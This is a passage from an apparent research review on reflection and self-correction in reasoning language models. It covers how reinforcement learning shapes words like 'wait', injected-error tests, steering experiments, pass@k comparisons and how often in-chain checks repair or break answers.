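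A small calculation suggests why a word can vanish like this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what GRPO does to any feature of an answer, such as containing a particular phrase. Suppose a group of *G* answers to one problem includes *n* right ones, and the feature appears in *k*⁺ of the right answers and *k*⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages shows that the push on the feature has the same sign as

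*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

This is the share of right answers that contain the feature minus the share of wrong answers that contain it. If "wait" appears in one of four right answers and three of four wrong ones, the difference is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and training suppresses it. The seeded solutions were short and correct, so "Wait," probably introduced few useful corrections. If a word doesn't help the model reach right answers, training suppresses it once it becomes more common in wrong ones.

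### Does "wait" signal a mistake?

How often a model writes "wait" doesn't show whether it does so at the right moments, so Kou and colleagues built an injected-error test. For each problem, they took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. In the pen problem, one opening would contain 26 × 3 = 78 and the other 26 × 3 = 68. The model continues each opening, and a program records whether a revision marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appears within the next two sentences.

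The hit rate *H* is how often a marker follows an error, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often one follows a clean opening. A model could raise its hit rate just by writing "wait" everywhere, so the test borrows two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

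The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is zero if the marker is equally common after errors and correct steps, and grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion, *c*, is high if the model rarely writes the marker in either case and negative if the model writes it often.

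The results for OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL were:

| Measure | Base model | After zero-RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait" after an injected error (*H*) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a clean opening (*F*) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, "wait" alone | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, "wait" alone | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity, any revision marker | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Criterion, any revision marker | 0.11 | −0.24 |

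For "wait" after training, *z*(0.737) is 0.63 and *z*(0.254) is −0.66, which gives a *d*′ of 1.29 and a *c* of about 0.01.

The model became both readier to write "wait" and better at distinguishing errors from clean openings when it did. If only the criterion for "wait" had moved, with sensitivity still at 0.77, the word would have followed about 65% of the errors and 35% of the clean openings. It actually followed more of the errors and fewer of the clean openings than that. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that heavy use would weaken the word's connection to errors, as often happens when a word becomes a grammatical marker in human languages.

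Most uses of "wait" can still be false alarms. If one opening in ten contained an error, then at the rates in the table, only about 21% of the openings followed by "wait" would contain one before training, and about 24% after. Error-free openings would outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than hits. A program that treats "wait" as a sign of an error would also need recalibrating for each checkpoint.

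The improvement may be specific to zero-RL, or to this run. In the OLMo-3 models that had supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning barely changed sensitivity to errors, which went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The test also covers only arithmetic errors that someone else inserted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to spot.

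### A word is not the behaviour

Kou and colleagues stress that they measured a word, "wait", and that a model can reflect without writing it. For example, Zeng and colleagues reported that zero-RL increased verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B from almost none to about half of its answers. In Kou and colleagues' samples, the same trained model produced "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses came after it had given its final answer. The two teams used different problems, but the most likely explanation is that the model learned to check its work using other words.

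The other possibility is that GPT-4o, which labelled the behaviours for Zeng and colleagues, overcounted the checking. Kou and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. They had a panel of people label 60 sentences that OLMo-3 produced either before zero-RL or late in it, and compared the panel's labels with those of two language models.

| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions before zero-RL | Revisions late in zero-RL |
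| --- | --- | --- |
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The Qwen judge reversed the trend. It labelled revisions throughout the base model's text, where people found almost none, so by its count training had halved the behaviour. It still agreed moderately well with the panel sentence by sentence, so the agreement score alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. The panel's own figure of 15.9% is very uncertain because it comes from only 60 sentences (the 95% interval runs from 4% to 36%). One small judge's failure doesn't discredit GPT-4o, but a trend in machine-labelled reflection needs some human checking before anyone relies on it heavily.

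Kou and colleagues also inserted "wait" after correct steps to test whether the word causes revision or merely accompanies it. A language-model judge counted more revisions after "Wait," than after "Next,", while an automatic comparison of the numbers showed no difference. Neither measure proved reliable when they checked it, so the question remains open.

### Why some models learn to use reflection and others don't

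In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied behaviours by changing which ones a model had before reinforcement learning began. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown puzzle for 250 steps. Both performed poorly at first. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%.

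GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' outputs for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working from the target back to the starting numbers). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout.

To test whether the behaviours made the difference, the researchers primed Llama with a little supervised fine-tuning on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every behavioural dataset included backtracking, alone or with other behaviours. After this priming, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Priming with empty chains of thought, or with meaningless filler as long as the real chains, left Llama at about 30% to 35% accuracy, so extra tokens alone did not help.

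Llama did just as well after being primed with solutions that displayed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers. The reward depended only on the model's own new attempts, so the examples just had to make backtracking and verification common enough for the model to try them.

When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Later in its training, the unprimed Qwen model stopped commenting on its attempts with phrases like "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until something worked. A count of reflective words would have fallen at that point, even though the model was still searching and rejecting failures.

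The backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues primed survived training, but the "Wait," that Kou and colleagues seeded did not. A plausible explanation is that backtracking was more useful for its task, though this is partly a guess because the experiments differ in model, task and algorithm. Solving Countdown mostly requires backing out of dead ends, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could learn to solve MATH problems well without starting any sentence with "Wait,".

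Priming on Countdown solutions might teach only Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing what Llama read before reinforcement learning. Verification and backtracking were rare in the 200,000 mathematical web documents they sampled. They selected documents that contained the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It improved little when it was instead pretrained on an equally large set of rewritten documents without the behaviours.

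Gandhi and colleagues provide the best causal evidence that reflection in the starting model affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, because they intervened on the behaviour and used sensible controls. However, they tested only two small models on one puzzle that rewards trial and error. Zeng and colleagues' larger Llama model learned to verify more on ordinary mathematics without priming, so a low starting rate of verification can be enough on some tasks.

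### Learning when to use a habit

A base model might be able to check its work but do it at the wrong times. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by using a trained model to determine when a base model should use its own abilities.

Venhoff and colleagues used a small additional network to sort the sentences of the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each category, they then found a steering vector, which is a direction in the base model's activations that nudges the model towards that kind of reasoning.

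The resulting hybrid steers the base model without changing its parameters. The base model writes the solution one token at a time, while the trained model reads the same text and predicts each next token. If the two models predict the same token, the base model continues. If they disagree, the program uses the trained model's activations to determine which category of reasoning should come next, and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

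Venhoff and colleagues measured how much the hybrid closed the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained model on three mathematics tests. For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained with zero-RL, it closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, it closed about 11%. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, while imitating another model's traces teaches it new kinds.

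The controls support this reasonably well. In two of the zero-RL pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model worse. Random timing also hurt, though the 32-billion-parameter model still closed 28% of the gap.

On the two harder tests, the hybrid fell short of its 76% average for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, closing only about 50% to 60% of the gap. Either those models learned something beyond timing, or the steering was too crude to reproduce it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the fine-tuned models could have either explanation too. The base model also isn't working alone, because the trained model has to run beside it to determine when and how to intervene.

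The result also concerns reasoning in general rather than reflection specifically. The categories lean towards mathematical work, and accuracy figures don't separate the benefit of checking from that of other steps, such as setting up an equation. On GSM8K, the hybrid came closest to the trained model when that model was Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (95.5% against 97.2%), which almost never writes "wait".

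*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes having an ability from deciding to use it. It treats producing a solution and deciding what to do with it as two tasks that share one set of parameters. It argues mathematically that reinforcement learning improves the decisions, while supervised fine-tuning on reflective examples can raise first-answer accuracy without producing real self-correction. That would be consistent with the difficulties Kumar and colleagues had with imitation, although they also found that plain reinforcement learning on single answers didn't improve revision.

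*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that draw an image, inspect it and edit it. The models' activations already indicated whether the image was right, and reinforcement learning barely changed that signal but greatly changed the edits. After reinforcement learning, three rounds of editing raised the share of initially wrong images that the activations placed firmly in the "right" region from 34% to 62%. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the share rose from 36% to 42%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models could already monitor their work, and training improved their control. OLMo-3's improvement at flagging errors seems to point the other way, but it was measured from what the model wrote. The information might already have been in its activations, with training making the text reflect it more closely.

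### Does training add ability or sharpen it?

The dispute over reflection is part of a larger debate about whether outcome rewards give a model any ability that its base model lacks. Much of that debate concerns pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, pass@1 for that problem is 1%, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

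Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more with 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

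Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% and drops B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only A.

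The base models' correct answers are the most relevant evidence about reflection. Yue and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to the hardest AIME problems and picked out correct ones by hand, which tended to be long and to contain reflection. So the base model could produce the kind of chain that people associate with reasoning models, though hand-picked examples don't show how rare such chains were. Lucky guesses explain little of the result. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems.

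*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. A small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model stayed well ahead of its base model even with 128 attempts. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual, reported solving problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) attributes those gains to tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles with letters laid out in a grid. Its own experiment used a family of synthetic programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never fully solved in 128 attempts.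 After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues ran the clearest test because they controlled everything the model had seen. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems needed more single steps than the output limit allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first became better at single steps, and later learned to combine several into one valid shortcut that had never appeared in its training data.

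These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new lines of reasoning by making the small steps within them more reliable. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. A test with 128 attempts would almost always find no correct solution. At 95% per step, the model succeeds on 36% of attempts. This improvement could be called a new ability or a sharpening of existing ones, and both descriptions would fit the same change in the model.

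The replies to Yue and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems that repeated sampling would not solve in practice, at least on suitable tasks with enough training. They don't show that it creates reflection, because they mainly measure how many problems the model solves. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the new skill was skipping steps, which is closer to consolidation than to checking.

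## Do checks inside the chain find and repair errors?

A check in a chain of thought can confirm a right step, repair a wrong one, miss an error or break a right step. In the pen problem, these outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Before the check | After the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a right step | 26 × 3 = 78 | 26 × 3 = 78 |
| Repairs a wrong step | 26 × 3 = 68 | 26 × 3 = 78 |
| Misses an error | 26 × 3 = 68 | 26 × 3 = 68 |
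| Breaks a right step | 26 × 3 = 78 | 26 × 3 = 68 |

Checks in reasoning models repair some wrong answers, but most leave the answer unchanged. A check affects accuracy only if it corrects a wrong answer or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Checks also catch far fewer of a model's own mistakes than of mistakes that researchers insert.

### Most checks keep the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests and collected 3,427 chains of thought from each. Another language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and agreed with about 94% of them. A program graded the candidate answers, and the researchers treated each stretch of text between consecutive candidates as a reflection.

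More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. This was true of both the four models trained by reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, and the four distilled models, which learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

Kang and colleagues call every unchanged answer "confirmatory", whether it was right or wrong. Counting reflections also makes repairs look rarer than they are, because models often restate an answer several times. Suppose 100 chains each contain a first answer and four reflections, for a total of 400 reflections. If four chains each contain one repair, only 1% of reflections are repairs, but accuracy rises by 4 percentage points.

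Some checks have almost no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call such steps decorative. To test a step, they change its numbers slightly, make the model answer at once, and record how far its confidence in its original answer moves. They then repeat the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, because a sound check ought to matter more when the work before it is faulty. The step's score averages the size of the two effects:

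score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they are altered. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. A step counts as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These are the only large 2026 models in the studies discussed here, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare ways of training them. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one case, a smaller Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result. Changing the numbers in that check moved the model's confidence by less than one part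 in a hundred billion.

Many of these steps were dispensable. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. The researchers also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains pruned this way. Its average chain on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

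A low score shows that a step didn't matter to one particular answer, but the model might still have acted on a check that found a mistake. A model can also solve some easy problems directly from the question, in which case no single step in the chain would score highly.

#### Do visible doubts reflect real uncertainty?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) looked for doubt in the activations of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's activations partway through a chain and predicts which multiple-choice option the model will finally pick. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start of the chain.

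In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. It was much less common on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, where the probe's accuracy rose gradually as R1 reasoned.

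R1's visible changes of course were more informative. Boppana and colleagues separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU chains in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Another language model labelled reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking, which made up 2.0% of steps in these confident chains and 4.5% in the others. This roughly twofold difference suggests that R1's "wait" is partly a sign of real uncertainty, but it is much too small to support the paper's summary, which says that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief.

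The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common within ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the written turns tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed a lot with the window size and the definition of a jump. The probe predicts the model's answer, whether or not it is correct, so a genuine shift in belief may correct an error or introduce one.

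### How many wrong answers do checks repair?

The best estimate comes from comparing a model's first candidate answer with its final one. The table gives averages over the five tests that Kang and colleagues used. The repair column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so correct first answers that the model changed to wrong ones are subtracted from the repairs.

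| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net | Tokens spent after first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Trained by reinforcement learning* | | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| *Distilled* | | | | |
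| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |

Later checks fixed about one in seven of R1-0528's wrong first answers, but this raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points because just 10.9% of its first answers were wrong. The table does not clearly show that models trained with reinforcement learning repair errors better than distilled models, especially since the models also differ in size and in the problems they get wrong.

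Difficulty matters much more. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, the net repair rate ranged from 29% to 67%, with R1-0528 and Qwen3-8B both at 67%. On the 2025 AIME, it ranged from 2% to 10%. Rereading presumably helps a model fix a slip in a problem it understands, but not find an idea it lacks. The MATH-500 rates may be somewhat inflated, though. Few first answers were wrong there, so if the model that marked candidate answers occasionally misread one, the resulting false repairs could noticeably raise the rate.

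These figures also leave out every repair made before the first candidate answer. If a model working on the pen problem writes 26 × 3 = 68 and corrects it to 78 before subtracting, Kang and colleagues count the whole passage as forward reasoning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about checks on intermediate steps, where much of the useful correction may happen.

They also tested what happens without the later checks. A small detector monitored Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stopped it as soon as an answer appeared. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. They then added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If so, the reasoning continued to a third candidate answer. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and reduced the token saving to 24.5%.

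#### Training on reflection mostly improves the first answer

Kang and colleagues investigated why training on long, reflective chains helps so much if checks after the first answer add so little. They made six versions of a training set by cutting correct chains off after the first, second and later candidate answers, up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered only about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

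Training on the longest chains produced better models than training on the shortest, even though the longest chains covered fewer problems. With chains written by Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. With chains written by DeepSeek-R1, first answers contributed 2.65 points and corrections 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

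Training the models on more corrections didn't make them better at correcting. Another experiment varied the share of training problems whose chain contained a successful repair, from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama, and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Kumar and colleagues had similar trouble with imitation, although their models revised in a separate attempt.

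Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern in the two cases that Kang and colleagues examined, both with models that had already learned from reasoning traces. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it made first answers 4.6 points more accurate and added 0.3 points to the gain from later reflection. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.7 and 0.1 points. Because better first answers leave fewer errors to fix, a steady gain from reflection implies a slightly higher repair rate per error. But most of the improvement came from more accurate first answers. The injected-error test gave a similar result for the OLMo-3 models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

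### Why do checks miss errors?

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't apply the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In the second case, the model continues the reply from there. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own reply, it must have had the necessary knowledge.

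The test used three sets of errors. The simplest were wrong answers to trivial questions such as 1 + 1. The others were faulty solutions to GSM8K problems, into which another model had inserted an error, and real mistakes that language models had made in harder mathematics. The table shows how often 14 ordinary chat models, none of them reasoning models, went on to reach the right answer:

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
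| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Self-Correction Bench tests whether models correct errors in their own replies as often as they correct the same errors in a user's message. The shortfall, or "blind spot", averaged 64.5% across the chat models. Adding "Wait" to the end of the faulty reply reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on mathematics.

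Part of the blind spot may come from when chat models stop writing. After "The answer is 3", such a model has finished a normal reply and can end its turn, but an added "Wait" makes it continue. Every test item contains an error, so the experiment can't measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. According to the formula for when revision helps, the added word could lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

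#### Reasoning models and planted errors

The blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models. The difference is especially clear in Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without a chain of thought using the same parameters. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time in ordinary mode, 86.8% in ordinary mode with "Wait" added, and 84.3% in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.7%, or 90.2% with "Wait" added. R1-0528, the reasoning model built on V3, scored 90.8% without it.

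Distillation also shrinks the blind spot, so a model can lose most of it without reinforcement learning of its own. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, 13% on GSM8K and under 1% on the harder mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model, had a blind spot of between 83% and 97%. When Tsui fine-tuned that chat model on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics, its blind spot fell by 76% on average.

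Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The median response in a typical collection of chat examples contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the medians in two collections of traces from reasoning models are 30 and 170. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations in the direction that distinguishes a user's error from its own raised the share of its "own" errors that it corrected on GSM8K from 1.9% to 31.4%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so the word seems to trigger correction in another way.

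#### A model's own mistakes are harder

R1-0528 reached the right answer after about 91% of the errors that Tsui planted, but repaired only about 14% of its own wrong first answers in the tests by Kang and colleagues. Some of this gap is because the problems in those tests were harder. Planted errors may also be easier for the model to catch than its own, because it might never have made them itself.

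Tsui found direct evidence of this in three small chat models. When he presented their own natural mistakes as the user's, they corrected only about 4% to 11% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The 64.5% blind spot therefore doesn't estimate what share of everyday mistakes a model could fix if it checked for them.

Even a correct check can fail to change the answer. Zhao and colleagues introduced errors into the work before a correct check and collected cases in which the model followed the faulty work and answered wrongly. They then shifted the model's activations on the check in a direction typical of steps that influence the answer. At best, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of those cases. The correct information was already in the text but the model hadn't used it, which Nelson and Narens's terms would describe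 as monitoring without control.

### Do checks break right answers?

In-chain checks correct more answers than they spoil, at least on average. All eight models tested by Kang and colleagues ended with higher average accuracy than they started with, though accuracy fell in a few cases on individual tests. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 53.3% to 52.1% on the 2024 AIME. These results are better than those from the prompted loops in which GPT-4 steadily lost accuracy.

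d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reach a more negative conclusion. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and searched more than a million chains for shifts, in which the model wrote a cue such as "wait" and also changed its approach. Shifts occurred in only 6.3% of the chains and didn't become more useful as training went on. For the smallest model, chains with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

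That comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that it almost never solved. The 2.6% figure therefore mostly reflects the puzzle's difficulty. The model also worked on mathematics and cryptic crosswords. On mathematics alone the gap was still large, at 14% against 33%, but it shrank to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. Crosswords showed no clear difference.

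The models also weren't very good reasoners. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's math accuracy only from 31% to 35%. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also studied DeepSeek-R1, but they report a shift rate of at most 0.25% in one analysis and about 5% in another, so that result is weak evidence.

In a separate experiment, the smallest model reconsidered its answers in a second call, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second call corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong. When these two rates are equal, accuracy rises only if it starts below 50%, as it did here.

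### Why chains with more reflection are often wrong

Models reflect more on questions they are likely to get wrong. This makes reflection look harmful even when it isn't, a problem known as confounding.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how strong the effect can be. They split the chains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B into paragraphs and counted any paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check" as reflection. Reflection took up 23.2% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on the harder MATH-500. On both tests, answers with more reflection were less accurate. But on GSM8K, reflection rose from 25.8% of the steps on easy questions to 37.5% on hard ones. Among questions of similar difficulty, the amount of reflection had no clear relation to accuracy.

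A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose reflection has no effect. A model answers 100 easy questions with 95% accuracy, reflecting on 25 of them, and 100 hard questions with 30% accuracy, reflecting on 40.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With reflection | 25, at 95% | 40, at 30% | 55% |
| Without reflection | 75, at 95% | 60, at 30% | 66% |

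Reflection appears to cost 11 points, only because more of the reflective answers are to hard questions.

Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier tests, which seems to contradict this. R1-0528 gave an average of 6.3 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.0 on the 2025 AIME. But the two teams counted different things, and on a hard problem a model may express doubt about many of its steps before it has any answer to restate.

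Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but, as with R1-Zero, a model may still reflect more in attempts that are already going badly. Yan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's next-token probabilities were more spread out just before reflection steps than before ordinary reasoning steps, a sign that the model was less certain. The 8-point gap that remained in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's comparison may therefore mean that shifts did harm, or only that they happened in attempts that were already failing.

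### Turning reflection up and down

To avoid confounding, researchers can change how much a model reflects and give it the same questions again. Yan and colleagues averaged a model's activations at the start of reflective paragraphs, did the same for other paragraphs, and took the difference as a "reflection direction". Adding this direction at the start of each new paragraph makes the model reflect more, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

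The experiments used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that isn't distilled, and two models distilled from R1. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model and test | Less reflection | Unchanged | More reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.3% (821) | 90.1% (1,596) | 90.3% (3,577) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 95.1% (748) | 95.2% (1,316) | 94.8% (3,746) |
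| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.4% (1,007) | 96.5% (1,489) | 96.4% (2,257) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 82.1% (2,738) | 86.0% (4,001) | 86.9% (6,018) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 89.2% (2,247) | 91.4% (3,315) | 91.9% (5,789) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 92.7% (2,993) | 93.1% (3,786) | 93.1% (5,029) |

Reducing reflection never raised accuracy on these two tests, so the correlation between reflection and wrong answers was misleading. But much of the reflection was unnecessary, since QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy when its chains became 21% to 32% shorter. Adding reflection made chains up to almost three times as long but changed accuracy by less than a point.

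Yan and colleagues conclude that reflection is more redundant in stronger models. On GSM8K, the same suppression lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 in one with 7 billion and 0.1 in one with 14 billion. GSM8K may be too easy to reveal a loss in the 14-billion-parameter model, because that model lost 2.2 points on MATH-500, making about a quarter more errors. The results for QwQ-32B are better evidence for the conclusion. Its accuracy also held up on three sets of exam questions in accounting, computer science and logic, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 6.4 points on accounting and 7.7 on computer science.

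In the two smaller Qwen models, the strongest suppression cut reflective text by 75% to 85% but also cut other reasoning by 34% to 44%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from missing calculations. The remaining checks may have been the most useful ones, so the small losses in accuracy don't show that a model could do without checking altogether.

NoWait, a simpler method, bans words such as "wait" from the output. Yan and colleagues compared it with their own method on the two distilled models and found that NoWait lost more accuracy for a similar number of tokens. That would make sense if some checks matter more than others, because a ban removes the words that mark a check whether or not the check is useful.

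Suppression had different effects on easy and hard questions. Yan and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 questions by how often R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally got them right:

| Normal accuracy on the question | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy with less reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 80% | 399 | 98.0% | 94.8% |
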